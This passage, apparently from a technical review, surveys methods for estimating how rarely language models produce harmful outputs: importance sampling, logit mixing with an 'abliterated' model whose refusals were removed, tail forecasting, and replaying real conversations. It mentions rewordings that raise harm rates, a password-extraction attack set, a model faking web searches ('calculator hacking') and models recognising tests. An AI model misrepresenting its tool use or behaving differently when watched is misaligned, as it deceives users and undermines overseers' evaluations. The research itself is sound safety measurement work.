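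In one test, on a toxic story with a probability of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, the best version needed about half as many samples as direct sampling, but its estimates still varied from run to run by more than their average value. On the three kinds of Llama request, its errors were 14%, 16% and 26%, which was better than Liu and colleagues' version of Angell and colleagues' method but no better than direct sampling should achieve. Liu and colleagues also tested an older technique from *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024), which guides partial responses with a learned prediction of how they will end. It did worst on the first two kinds of request and found no harmful answers to the third, where the probability of harm was 0.25%.

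Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, take samples from a series of tilted distributions of increasing strength, with a score such as reading difficulty in place of the reward. Instead of training a model to produce the tilted distribution, they use a Markov chain, a sequence of samples in which each text is a modification of the one before:

1. Cut the current text at a random point and let the model write a new ending.
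2. Accept the new text if the tilt favours it. Otherwise accept it with a probability that falls as its score gets worse, and keep the old text if it fails.
3. Repeat many times, then increase the strength of the tilt and continue.

After enough steps, the texts follow the tilted distribution. Dorman and colleagues then combine the samples from all the strengths and reweight them to recover probabilities under the original model. When the same model writes the new endings, its probabilities cancel out, so the method doesn't need access to weights or token probabilities, though it does need a way to make the model continue a partial text.

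*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* tested its method on TinyStories-8M, an 8-million-parameter model that writes simple children's stories. The rare events were extremely high or low reading-difficulty scores and log-probabilities. The method's roughly 8 million completions reached scores far beyond those in 4.2 million direct samples, which took about the same number of generated tokens. According to a plain-language summary of the paper, the rarest had an estimated probability of one in a hundred trillion.

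The estimates in the far tail are less certain than the rest. Doubling the number of steps changed some of them by nearly their own size, so Dorman and colleagues consider them likely to be right only to the order of magnitude. Unexpectedly, many of the sampled texts that were hardest to read repeated the same syllable dozens of times. The model gave some of these texts a fairly high probability, although no person would write them.

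Harm is harder to search for this way than reading difficulty. A Markov chain needs a score that improves gradually, but a judge that labels answers only as harmful or harmless gives every answer the same score until the first harmful one appears. The chain can also miss harmful responses that differ greatly from everything it has visited. Yang and colleagues used the method to estimate the probability that a chosen word appears in a short text. It was accurate for moderately common words but produced no examples of words with a probability below about 10⁻⁵.

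Their own method trains a copy of the model to make the event more common, with a KL penalty for moving away from the original. They used token probabilities to calculate accurate reference values for these word events, even at one in a billion. For 60 events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, a trained copy and 128 samples typically gave an estimate within a factor of about 15 in at least 95% of repeated runs. Training each copy took 38,400 samples, but for events between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, direct sampling would still have needed more than 800 times as much total computation.

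These tests reach much lower probabilities than those of Angell and colleagues, but their task is easier because the probability of the chosen word provides a training signal at every step, even if the word never appears. Harmful answers have no such obvious signal. If a researcher's substitute for it covers only some kinds of harm, the proposal will miss the others, as in the narrow example. For events that required three words, the largest gain was about 35-fold after counting the compute used for training, and direct sampling took less compute for the more common combinations.

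### Rewording a request

An accurate estimate for one prompt may be a poor guide to slightly different prompts. Angell and colleagues asked another language model, Grok-3, for 25 ordinary rewordings of each StrongREJECT request, with no attempt to defeat safety training. Grok-3 refused to reword four requests, which left 309 requests and 7,725 rewordings. Using importance sampling, they found that rewording could change the harm probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated harm probability was 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ with the original wording and 0.28 with the most harmful rewording.

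The highest of 25 noisy estimates is likely to be too high, so they checked the result by direct sampling. For 100 of the requests, they sampled 100 answers to the original and 100 to the rewording with the highest estimate. Much of the increase was real, since the share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

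These differences make it risky to fit a sharpening exponent to one wording and apply it to another. The experiment measured only tuned models, so it doesn't show where the differences came from. The reference models may already have responded differently to the rewordings, or tuning may have suppressed harm more on some wordings than others. Estimating the same harm probabilities under the reference models would distinguish these explanations.

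Angell and colleagues also used the estimates to predict the worst case among new requests. If F(τ) is the share of requests with a harm probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n independent new requests exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

If 1% of requests have a harm probability above 0.1, a hundred new requests have a 63% chance of including at least one such request. Angell and colleagues randomly assigned 30% of the rewordings to an evaluation set and used it to predict the worst case in the remaining 70%. The predictions were close to the actual results at several thresholds.

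This was a favourable test, because rewordings of the same request could fall into both sets. Real users would also send requests unlike any in the benchmark. The evaluation set contained about 2,300 rewordings, so it provides little information about prompts rarer than one in 2,300, and the formula assigns zero probability to exceeding the highest harm probability in the set. Predicting beyond that point requires an assumption about the shape of the tail of harm probabilities across prompts, which extreme value theory can supply.

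## Predicting a safe model's failure rate from less safe versions

Importance sampling draws responses from one less safe model and corrects for the difference between that model and the safe one. Another approach is to build a series of models between the two, measure the harm probability in those that produce harmful outputs often enough to count, and extrapolate the trend to the safe model. This works only if the harm probability changes predictably along the series.

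### Models between the reference and the tuned model

Let π₁ be the exact optimum of KL-regularised training with some reward r and coefficient β. Had the developer used the coefficient β/λ instead, the optimum would multiply each reference probability by exp(λr/β). For any one prompt, exp(r/β) is the ratio π₁/π_ref times a constant, so the reward drops out of the formula:

π_λ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)^(1−λ) · π₁(y|x)^λ / Z_λ(x)

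This is a geometric mixture of the two models, and Z_λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting λ = 0 gives the reference model and λ = 1 the tuned one. Other positive values of λ give the optimum for a coefficient of β/λ, so if β is 0.1, λ = 1/2 gives the optimum for 0.2 and λ = 2 gives the optimum for 0.05. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*. The two models therefore determine the optimum at every regularisation strength, even if the reward is unknown. This holds only if the reward stays the same and π₁ is the optimum for β.

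Nobody can sample from the exact mixture of two language models, because Z_λ is a sum over every possible response. Liu and colleagues therefore mix the models' logits, the scores a model gives each possible next token before converting them to probabilities. At each step, they add (1 − λ) times the reference model's logits to λ times the tuned model's, draw a token from the result, and feed it to both models.

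The two kinds of mixing can give quite different harm probabilities. Suppose that harmful answers always begin with "Sure", and that the safe model usually turns back to a refusal even after that opening:

| | Less safe model | Exact mixture, λ = 1/2 | Token-by-token mixture, λ = 1/2 | Safe model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of opening with "Sure" | 0.5 | 0.020 | 0.091 | 0.01 |
| Chance of harm after "Sure" | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
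| Harm probability | 0.495 | 0.0098 | 0.046 | 0.0001 |

After "Sure", the models' probabilities differ sharply, so their geometric averages add up to only about 0.2. The exact mixture multiplies the probability of this opening by that factor before the final rescaling. Token-by-token mixing rescales at each step, which removes the factor. Extending a straight line on a logarithmic scale through the harm probabilities at λ = 0 and λ = 1/2 gives a prediction for the safe model of 0.0002 with exact mixing, which is twice the true value, and 0.004 with token-by-token mixing, which is 42 times the true value.

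Liu and colleagues compared token-by-token mixtures with models retrained at the corresponding KL coefficients. In one test, the reward depended only on whether a summary had an acceptable length, and both kinds of model received similar rewards and wrote summaries of similar lengths. In another, an automatic judge compared summaries of 1,000 Reddit posts, and the win rates generally agreed even at λ = 10. A third test measured how often a model gave the human-preferred summary the higher average log-probability per token, and the gap between mixed and retrained models widened as λ rose. *DeRaDiff* (2026), which applies the same idea to diffusion models, also found that mixtures were most stable with λ between 0 and 1. These tests all measured typical behaviour, so they provide little evidence about the accuracy of a mixture's rarest outputs.

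### The slope and curvature of the harm curve

For an exact mixture, the shape of the harm curve follows from the log-ratio of the two models:

T(y) = ln[π₁(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

The mixture gives each response a weight of π_ref · exp(λT). Let A(λ) be the total weight of the harmful responses. The harm probability is then P(λ) = A(λ)/Z_λ, and its logarithm is ln A(λ) − ln Z_λ.

Brekelmans, Masrani and colleagues (2020), in *All in the Exponential Family*, show that the first derivative of ln Z_λ is the average of T under the mixture and the second derivative is its variance. This holds for a geometric path between any two distributions. The same calculation works for ln A(λ), except that the average and variance then cover only harmful responses. Subtracting gives

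slope of ln P = (mean of T among harmful responses) − (mean of T among all responses)

curvature of ln P = (variance of T among harmful responses) − (variance of T among all responses)

The slope is negative when the safe model suppresses harmful responses more than it suppresses the average response. The curve is nearly straight if the two variances stay nearly equal along the whole path. Equality at one point doesn't guarantee this, because the variances can change with λ.

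When harm is rare, nearly all responses are harmless, so the condition is that log-ratios vary about as much among harmful responses as among harmless ones. When harm is common, the difference between the two groups adds to the overall variance and bends the curve downwards. This difference does not affect the curvature of the log-odds of harm, which is the variance among harmful responses minus the variance among harmless ones, however common harm is.

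Linear extrapolation can fail badly, as in the earlier reward example, where 1% of harmful responses scored +2 and the rest −4. If λ = 1 is the optimum at β = 0.25, the harm probability falls from 10⁻⁴ at λ = 0 to 9 × 10⁻⁶ at λ = 0.25. A line through the logarithms of these two values predicts about 7 × 10⁻⁹ at λ = 1, but the true value is 3 × 10⁻³, about 400,000 times higher. Among harmful responses, T takes two values 24 nats apart, so its variance becomes very large as the misjudged responses gain weight, and the curve turns upwards.

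### Logit Path Extrapolation

Pernice and Aranguri (2026) turned the idea into an estimation method called Logit Path Extrapolation. Their safe model was Qwen 3 4B, and their less safe model was an "abliterated" copy of it. Abliteration finds and removes a direction in the network's activations that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, which largely stops the model from refusing. They mixed the two models' logits token by token, with the abliterated copy at λ = 0 and the original at λ = 1.

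They used the 200 standard requests in HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful prompts, and treated each request separately:

1. Start at λ = 0.95 and move towards the abliterated model in steps of 0.05, sampling ten responses (or "rollouts") at each step. Stop when at least half of them comply with the request.
2. Turn round and move back towards the original model, sampling between 13 and 100 responses at each step. Stop at the first step with no compliant response.
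3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate and read off its value at λ = 1.

Fitting a separate line for each prompt avoids the error that comes from pooling prompts whose harm rates fall at different speeds. Pernice and Aranguri suggest that the method could also estimate how often a whole red-teaming pipeline finds a harmful answer, but if the pipeline tries many prompts, its overall rate would pool them and the error would return.

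They found that the logarithm of the compliance rate was roughly linear in λ when compliance was not close to 100%, and they fitted the line to rates below 50%. The curvature formula explains why high rates do not fit, and it suggests that a 50% cut-off is too high. Suppose that T has one value for all harmful responses and another for all harmless ones, and that the harm probability is 0.9 at λ = 0 and one in a million at λ = 1. The log-odds then fall in an exactly straight line, so a line fitted to them would predict the correct rate at λ = 1. A line fitted to the exact log-probabilities from λ = 0.15 to 0.40 in steps of 0.05, where the rates fall from 45% to 1.5%, predicts four in a million.

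The stopping rule may also push estimates up. If the true rate at some step is 0.66%, a sample of 100 responses has about an even chance of containing no compliant response, and the fit then leaves out that step. If the sample contains at least one, the measured rate is at least 1%. The last point on the line therefore tends to be too high, which makes the fitted decline too shallow.

### What the 30-fold saving measures

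The main reported result is that the method needs up to 30 times fewer rollouts than direct sampling to separate two groups of prompts. Pernice and Aranguri took the prompts on which Qwen 3 4B never complied in 100 rollouts and divided them by whether the model complied at least once in 100,000 rollouts. The 30-fold figure does not measure how accurate the estimated probabilities are.

Their score, the AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt with a failure gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen prompt without one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Multiplying every estimate by 1,000 would leave the score unchanged, so a method could rank the prompts perfectly while being wrong about every probability.

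Direct sampling does poorly on this test because it can miss rare failures entirely. If a prompt has a failure probability of 10⁻⁴, 1,000 rollouts have a 90% chance of containing no failure. The estimate is then zero, the same as for a prompt that never fails. Logit Path Extrapolation gives almost every prompt a nonzero estimate, so it can rank prompts before the original model produces any failures. This would help a tester choose which of 200 prompts to examine more closely. But a developer who has to determine whether a failure rate is one in 100,000 or one in ten million needs the probability itself, and the published comparison doesn't show how accurate a typical estimate is.

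The test also sorts prompts imprecisely, because a prompt with a failure probability of one in 100,000 has a 37% chance of ending up in the group without failures. The 100,000 direct samples per prompt cannot show whether the line stays straight at much lower probabilities.

Using thirty times fewer rollouts reduces the computation needed to generate the text by only about 15 times, because mixing logits requires running both models for every token. Liu and colleagues note that this doubles the decoding time and memory. The work of judging the responses still falls thirtyfold.

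### The comparison with importance sampling

Logit Path Extrapolation also ranked the prompts better than importance sampling. In that comparison, however, importance sampling drew every response from the abliterated model and weighted the compliant ones by their probability ratios. Pernice and Aranguri also tried dividing by the sum of the weights, but this performed worse.

This baseline left out the refinements that Angell and colleagues use to keep the proposal close to the target. The comparison therefore shows only that Logit Path Extrapolation beats a crude form of importance sampling on one pair of models, not which method would perform better if both were well tuned.

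The published savings do not settle the question either, because the 30-fold saving is for ranking prompts, while the 10- to 20-fold saving that Angell and colleagues report is for estimating probabilities.

More samples can eventually correct an importance sampling estimate, but if the true curve bends, they would make a path estimate more precise without removing the error from fitting a straight line.

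### When the two models fail in different ways

In an online discussion of the method, a commenter objected that the less safe model may fail in very different ways from the safe model. In the commenter's example, a tester worries that a model will insult its users. The safe model calls the user a "numbskull" once in a million responses and a "buffoon" once in 100,000. The less safe model often says "numbskull" but almost never "buffoon". Moving towards the less safe model therefore makes "numbskull" common and leaves "buffoon" rare, so the line reflects the rate of "numbskull" and predicts about one insult in a million responses, when the true rate is 11 in a million.

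Suppose the less safe model says "numbskull" half the time and "buffoon" once in ten million responses. On the path between the models, "buffoon" becomes the more common insult only beyond λ = 0.87, where the two together occur about once in 80,000 responses. If a tester sampled 100 responses per step, the data for the fitted line would end near λ = 0.35. Every insult in the sample would be "numbskull", and the points would lie close to a smooth curve, so the tester could not detect the error from the quality of the fit.

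Yang and colleagues call the same problem under-coverage when it arises in importance sampling. There, if one of the missing responses happens to be sampled, it can get an enormous weight, which at least signals the problem. In path extrapolation, a single "buffoon" would count the same as any other insult, so it would give no such signal.

The commenter proposed mixing the models differently, by capping the ratio of the less safe model's probability to the safe model's for each token. With a cap of 2, a token with a probability of 0.001 under the safe model could have a probability of at most 0.002 in the mixture. The product of the caps over a response limits how much more likely any event can become. With a cap of 2 on each of 100 tokens, that limit is 2¹⁰⁰, so the guarantee means little unless the mixture raises probabilities at only a few important tokens. The commenter therefore suggested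 training the less safe model to set the cap at each token, but was unsure whether the straight-line trend would still hold.

In their reply, the authors welcomed the idea but considered it closer to importance sampling than to Logit Path Extrapolation, because it is essentially a way to choose which distribution to sample from. This addresses the proposed remedy more than the objection. The cap alone would not solve the problem, because it stops failures from becoming too common in the mixture, whereas the less safe model makes "buffoon" too rare. Keeping a share of the target's own predictions at every token, as Angell and colleagues do, limits the ratio in the direction that matters here.

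The existing data could help determine how often real models differ like this. For some HarmBench prompts, the 100,000 rollouts include failures by the original model. Computing the probability of those responses under the abliterated model would show whether abliteration made all of them more likely or only some. Removing the refusal direction should mainly increase the failures that refusal would have prevented. If the original model sometimes complies because it misclassifies a harmful request as harmless, the edit might change the rate of those failures much less.

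### A less safe model that is not the reference

The abliterated model was a copy of the finished Qwen 3 4B with the refusal direction removed, not the reference model from which Qwen 3 4B's training started. The slope and curvature formulas still apply to an exact mixture of the finished model and this copy, because they hold for any two distributions that give nonzero probability to the same responses. But the theorem about KL coefficients does not apply, so a point halfway along the path between the two models is not the model that training with a larger KL penalty would have produced.

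The straight lines are therefore not evidence that harm falls exponentially as KL-regularised training gets stronger. Repeating the experiment with the actual reference model would bring the test closer to the theory, but it might make the estimates worse. A raw base model's outputs differ from those of its chat version in style, format and length as well as safety, and these differences would add to the variance of T. An abliterated copy's outputs mostly match the original's in these other respects, which may be one reason the lines were so straight.

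### Starting from an amplified model

If fine-tuning has introduced harm, the model before tuning is the safer one, and moving back towards it makes the harm rarer. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) moves in the opposite direction, past the tuned model, by adding a multiple of the change in logits from fine-tuning to the tuned model's logits. A multiple of 0.3 corresponds to λ = 1.3 in the notation above.

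The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on a dataset in which 5% of the examples contained bad medical advice. When they asked the model an unrelated question about a marriage, about one response in 10,000 was harmful. Amplification with a multiple of 0.3 raised the rate to one in 30. In a second test, they sampled OLMo 2 1B 5% of the way through a reinforcement learning run. The ordinary model refused a harmful request in all 50,000 samples, but the amplified model complied once in 25. By the end of the run, the ordinary model complied once in 100, so amplification had given an early warning. Goodfire presents the method as a way to find rare behaviours and warns that the amplified rate overstates how common they are.

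*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses an amplified model to estimate the original rate. ALE needs labelled responses from only one point on the path, whereas Logit Path Extrapolation needs them from several. The proportion of harmful responses gives the failure rate at that point, and the token probabilities recorded during generation give the slope of the log harm probability. For token-by-token mixing, this slope is an average over the harmful responses. Each response's contribution is calculated by taking the log-ratio of each chosen token, subtracting the average log-ratio of all the tokens the mixture could have chosen at that step, and summing the differences over the response.

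ALE then follows the tangent line with this slope back to the original model. If the curvature is c and the distance is d, the error in the log-probability is about c·d²/2. Over a distance of 1, a curvature of −4 would make the estimate about seven times too high, and +4 would make it about seven times too low. In the "Sure" example, the tangent at the middle of the token-by-token path predicts a harm probability of 6 × 10⁻⁴ for the safe model, six times the true value.

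Sampling noise also affects the estimate. If the sums have a standard deviation of 3 nats and the batch contains 20 harmful responses, the standard error of the slope is about 0.67, enough to change the estimate by a factor of two over a distance of 1. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* states that the method assumes the local slope remains representative along the path. Labelling a second batch closer to the original model would test that assumption but reduce the saving.

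## From tested prompts to deployment

Importance sampling and path extrapolation estimate the probability of a harmful output for one prompt at a time. A deployed model receives far more prompts than anyone can test, and much of the risk may come from a few that the testers never tried. Researchers have estimated this risk by extrapolating from the riskiest prompts in a test set, by searching artificial distributions of prompts, and by replaying conversations from earlier deployments. Each estimate applies only to the kind of prompts used to produce it.

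### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Anthropic's forecasting method measures the harm probability p of each prompt in a test set and uses the highest values to predict how high p would go in a larger set. A forecast is possible even if no prompt is likely to produce harm, as long as the tester can measure small values of p. The method uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima and tails, and the tail here is that of harm probabilities across prompts. It has four steps:

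1. Convert each harm probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). The score rises with p but has no upper limit, so extending a line through the scores never gives a probability above 1.
2. Take the ten highest scores. In a test of m prompts, the highest estimates the score that one prompt in m exceeds, the second highest the score that two in m exceed, and so on.
3. Let S be the share of prompts that exceed a given score, and fit the straight line ln S = aψ + b, where a is negative.
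4. For a deployment of n prompts, set S to 1/n, solve for ψ and convert it back to a probability.

On such a line, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose that a tester tries 1,000 prompts, and that on the fitted line one prompt in 100 has a harm probability above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a harm probability above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, so each further factor of ten shrinks it by another third:

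| Share of prompts | Harm probability that they exceed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0022 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.017 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.065 |

The forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts is therefore 0.017, about 170 times the highest value in the test.

The same line gives the share of prompts above any chosen harm probability, including values that Angell and colleagues' worst-case formula does not cover. It also gives the chance of at least one harmful response when each prompt gets one response. If the line also holds for the less risky prompts, the average harm probability in the example is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶, and a million prompts have a 74% chance of producing at least one harmful response. More than 90% of that average comes from prompts rarer than one in 1,000, so the result depends almost entirely on the extrapolated part of the line.

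### How accurate the forecasts were

To test the method, Anthropic's researchers had a language model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. In most tests, they used one fixed sentence of instructions as the harmful output, because they could compute its exact probability in a single pass through the network. For two Claude models and their base versions, they used 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest probability of the harmful output among 10,000 to 90,000 other requests.

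The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Their average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 powers of ten for a method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. Accuracy improved with larger test sets, and forecasts for 90,000 requests based on a test set of 900 were within a factor of ten 86% of the time. The forecasts underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the normal distribution method.

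The forecasts of the chance of at least one harmful output covered up to 500,000 requests. The researchers built the largest sets by drawing repeatedly from the same 100,000 requests, so these sets could not include kinds of request too rare to appear among those 100,000. The tests extrapolated by at most about three orders of magnitude, whereas going from 1,000 test prompts to 4.4 billion messages a day would require extrapolating by more than six.

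The probability of a fixed sentence also excludes every other wording of the same instructions. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 responses per request and counted those that contained a keyword for the substance. The average error was only 0.17 powers of ten, but they excluded substances for which a request in the test set had already reached a probability of 0.5.

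In all these tests, the same process generated the test requests and the larger set, which matters because harm probabilities are so sensitive to wording. The researchers also forecast which of two Claude models would write the more dangerous request on a fixed budget. They were right 63% of the time, and 79% when the two results differed by more than a factor of 100. The worst case therefore depends on who or what writes the prompts, and the researchers did not test a forecast on prompts from a different source.

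### When the test set misses a rare group

*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows mathematically why these forecasts are usually too high. The method fits log-survival, ln S, as a linear function of the score and then inverts the line. Random scatter in the ten highest scores makes the line too shallow, so the score it predicts for a very rare prompt tends to be too high.

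Even if the line in the example is exactly true, the forecast is too high on average. Over many test sets of 1,000 prompts, the average forecast score for 100,000 prompts corresponds to a harm probability of about 0.059, while the average score of the actual worst prompt corresponds to about 0.025. This bias grows with the length of the extrapolation, which agrees with the slight overestimates that Anthropic found. The bias can disappear if the tail is not straight, and the forecast can be too low if high scores become rare more slowly than the line assumes.

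A more dangerous error occurs when the test set contains no prompts from a rare, high-risk group. If a fraction ε of all prompts belongs to the group, the chance that m test prompts include none of them while n deployment prompts include at least one is

(1 − ε)^m · [1 − (1 − ε)^n]

Suppose that one prompt in 20,000 belongs to a group with a harm probability of 0.5. With 1,000 test prompts and 100,000 deployment prompts, there is a 94% chance that the group is absent from the test but appears in deployment. The forecast from such a test would be about 0.017 for the worst deployment prompt, which is 30 times too low. The estimated average harm probability would be 1.3 × 10⁻⁶, although the rare group alone contributes 2.5 × 10⁻⁵.

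As in path extrapolation, a good straight-line fit does not rule out this error, and sampling more responses to the same prompts would not help. By the earlier 3/N rule, the tester would need about 60,000 prompts for a 95% chance of including at least one from the group.

### Tails in real conversations, and training to straighten them

Schwarzer and Niekum checked their analysis on WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT. They repeatedly drew 5,000 conversations, used them to forecast the highest score among another 50,000, and compared the forecast with the actual maximum. Their unit of error was the rise in score when prompts become e times rarer. For a perfectly straight tail, the average error should be +0.79.

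It was +0.83 for the text's average unpredictability per token, close to the theory, but +1.85 for response length, +2.46 for a toxicity classifier's score and −0.66 for total unpredictability. No single correction would fix all of these forecasts. Schwarzer and Niekum attribute the large overestimates to scores with an upper limit, because the line continues past that limit but the real maximum cannot.

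Most of these scores do not measure harm. The closest is the probability that a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, begins its reply with one of 38 offensive tokens, computed only for conversations that the dataset marks as toxic or flagged. The analysis shows that the shape of a tail depends on the score and the prompts, but it doesn't show what the tail of dangerous answers looks like.

They then tried training models to have straighter tails. The loss was the squared difference between the forecast and actual highest scores, plus a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. In the main experiment, Qwen3-0.6B had to keep a one-word password secret. Most prompts were hand-designed attempts to extract it, and about 0.3% were much stronger attacks optimised by a search algorithm. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of the strong attacks, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained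 some.

Training reduced the typical error in forecasts of the worst leak probability from a factor of nearly 60 to less than two, and reduced the probability itself by about 40 powers of ten. Ordinary training to suppress leaks made the model about as safe but improved the forecasts less, and it changed the model's behaviour on WildChat prompts more than 100 times as much, measured by KL divergence. In three runs with Qwen3-8B, the typical forecast error fell only from a factor of about 12 to about 9.

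Training can also make a model more predictable by making it worse. In an illustrative run without a safeguard against this, the forecast leak probability for one password was 35% before training, when the true worst case was 93%. After training, the forecast was 97.8% and the true worst case was 98.3%. In the main experiments, Schwarzer and Niekum therefore blocked any update that would reduce the forecast error by raising a prompt's risk. The training data also included the strong attacks, so the success does not extend to a dangerous group that nobody has identified.

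### Artificial distributions of prompts

Another approach is to define the distribution of prompts exactly. Wu and Hilton (2024) ran an early test of this in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They used transformers with one, two or four layers and eight distributions in which a program drew each token independently, for example random hexadecimal characters or English words. The rare event was a chosen token becoming the model's most likely next token. They ran about four billion random inputs through each model to establish the true probabilities, then gave each estimation method 65,536 model calls to estimate those between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵.

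One method used importance sampling on the prompts. It drew each prompt x with a probability proportional to

D(x) · exp(M(x)/T)

where D is the original prompt distribution, M(x) is the model's logit for the chosen token and T is a constant. This is the tilted distribution again, with the logit in place of the reward and T in place of β. Another method, called Quadratic Logit Decomposition, split the model's internal activations into two parts and recombined parts from different inputs. It thereby turned 65,536 samples into about four billion artificial ones, on the assumption that the two parts were independent. Importance sampling gave the better estimates overall, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling.

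That comparison depended on how Wu and Hilton scored the estimates. For a true probability p and an estimate q, they used the loss

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. An estimate of zero has infinite loss, and methods that search for dangerous prompts often return zero because they find none. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted the estimates before scoring them, using a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an evaluator of a deployed model would not have.

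Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replaced this with a loss that stays finite at zero:

loss = ∫ (t − p) · (t + ε)^(−α) dt, integrated from p to q

ε is a small positive constant, and α sets how much worse it is to underestimate than to overestimate. At α = 2 with ε = 0, the formula gives Wu and Hilton's loss. If α stays at 2 and ε is a thousandth of the true probability, an estimate of zero gives a loss of about 993. At α = 1.5, overestimating and underestimating by the same factor give about the same loss. To compare events of different rarity, Parulekar and Liu also multiply each loss by a power of the true probability, which keeps the more common events from dominating the average.

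The paper's estimator searches the space of internal activations in stages. When overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally, it beat the strongest earlier method on two of the three small models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, Quadratic Logit Decomposition could do better because it tends to overestimate. An evaluator therefore needs to decide how serious a missed danger would be before choosing a method. The rankings come from the same kind of random token strings, so they may not hold for prompts that people write.

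*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to commercial models. Their method, RareTrap, uses the vocabulary of a second, "surrogate" model to convert random numbers into strings of 40 tokens. It needs no access to the target model beyond its responses. One event they studied was a response of at least 20,000 tokens, which wastes computing power.

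RareTrap starts with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 10% with the longest responses. It then makes small changes to these prompts, accepts only changes that keep the response above the length cut-off for that 10%, and again keeps the top 10%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the three cut-offs were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and 33.5% of the last set reached 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability of a response that long is therefore 0.1³ · 0.335, or about 3.4 × 10⁻⁴. This estimate took 3,700 evaluations, and the same number of direct samples would have found only about one such response on average. The estimate for GPT-5.4 at its highest effort setting was 0.013.

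These numbers do not predict how often users will see the problem. Changing only the surrogate model, and with it the random prompts, lowered the estimate for one Nvidia model from 0.545 to 0.0093. Eshra and colleagues describe their distributions as controlled references for comparing models, and warn against reading the results as deployment rates. Even the ranking of two models could depend on the surrogate. The estimates agreed with direct sampling in four configurations, but these checks did not cover much rarer events.

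### Replaying real conversations

A developer with a model already in use can sample the prompts that people send. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four GPT-5-series deployments. They cut each conversation off after a user's message, had a new model write the next reply, and used an automatic judge to look for 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour. They used the frequency of each behaviour among the new replies as their forecast. After release, they applied the same judge to real traffic.

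The simulation correctly predicted whether prohibited content would become more or less common in 12 of the 13 cases (92%) where its frequency changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The company's standard tests, which reuse prompts that had caused trouble before, were right in 7 (54%). Three of their six misses concerned extremist content, for which the tests found no failures in any model and so predicted no change. Across all 27 comparable cases, including those with smaller changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the standard tests in 16.

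Predicting the rates themselves was harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The simulation was more accurate than that assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. Williams and colleagues fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the outcomes, and made those for earlier models retrospectively.

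The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for information. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the true rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The main cause seems to have been differences between the simulated and real environments, such as in how the tools behaved. Without such differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

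Replaying conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from standard evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. OpenAI reports 5.1% for simulated conversations. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, harm probabilities measured on obvious test prompts will be too low, and so will any extrapolation from them.

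The method cannot measure very rare harms. OpenAI estimates that the lowest rate the method can measure is about one in 200,000 messages. At 4.4 billion messages a day, a behaviour at that rate would occur 22,000 times daily. An unknown kind of misbehaviour has to be more common to be discovered, at about one in 35,000, because Williams and colleagues assume that they would find a new type only if it appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 samples.

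The forecasts also depend on which conversations the researchers replay. Their data left out business customers, API traffic, and conversations with attached files. When they replayed 100,000 public WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead of recent ChatGPT traffic, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. They could still identify the better of two models 64% of the time with the public data, so outside auditors can learn something without private logs.

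### What fine-tuning does to a fitted tail

An update changes each prompt's probability of harm, so it could invalidate a tail forecast even if users' prompts stay the same. The forecast would need only a simple correction if one sharpening exponent γ described the update. When harm is rare and harmful and harmless responses are equally spread out, sharpening multiplies −ln p by γ and so lowers every score ψ by ln γ. The prompts keep their order, and the fitted line shifts without changing slope. With γ = 2, the earlier forecast of 0.017 for the worst of 100,000 prompts would fall to about 0.0003.

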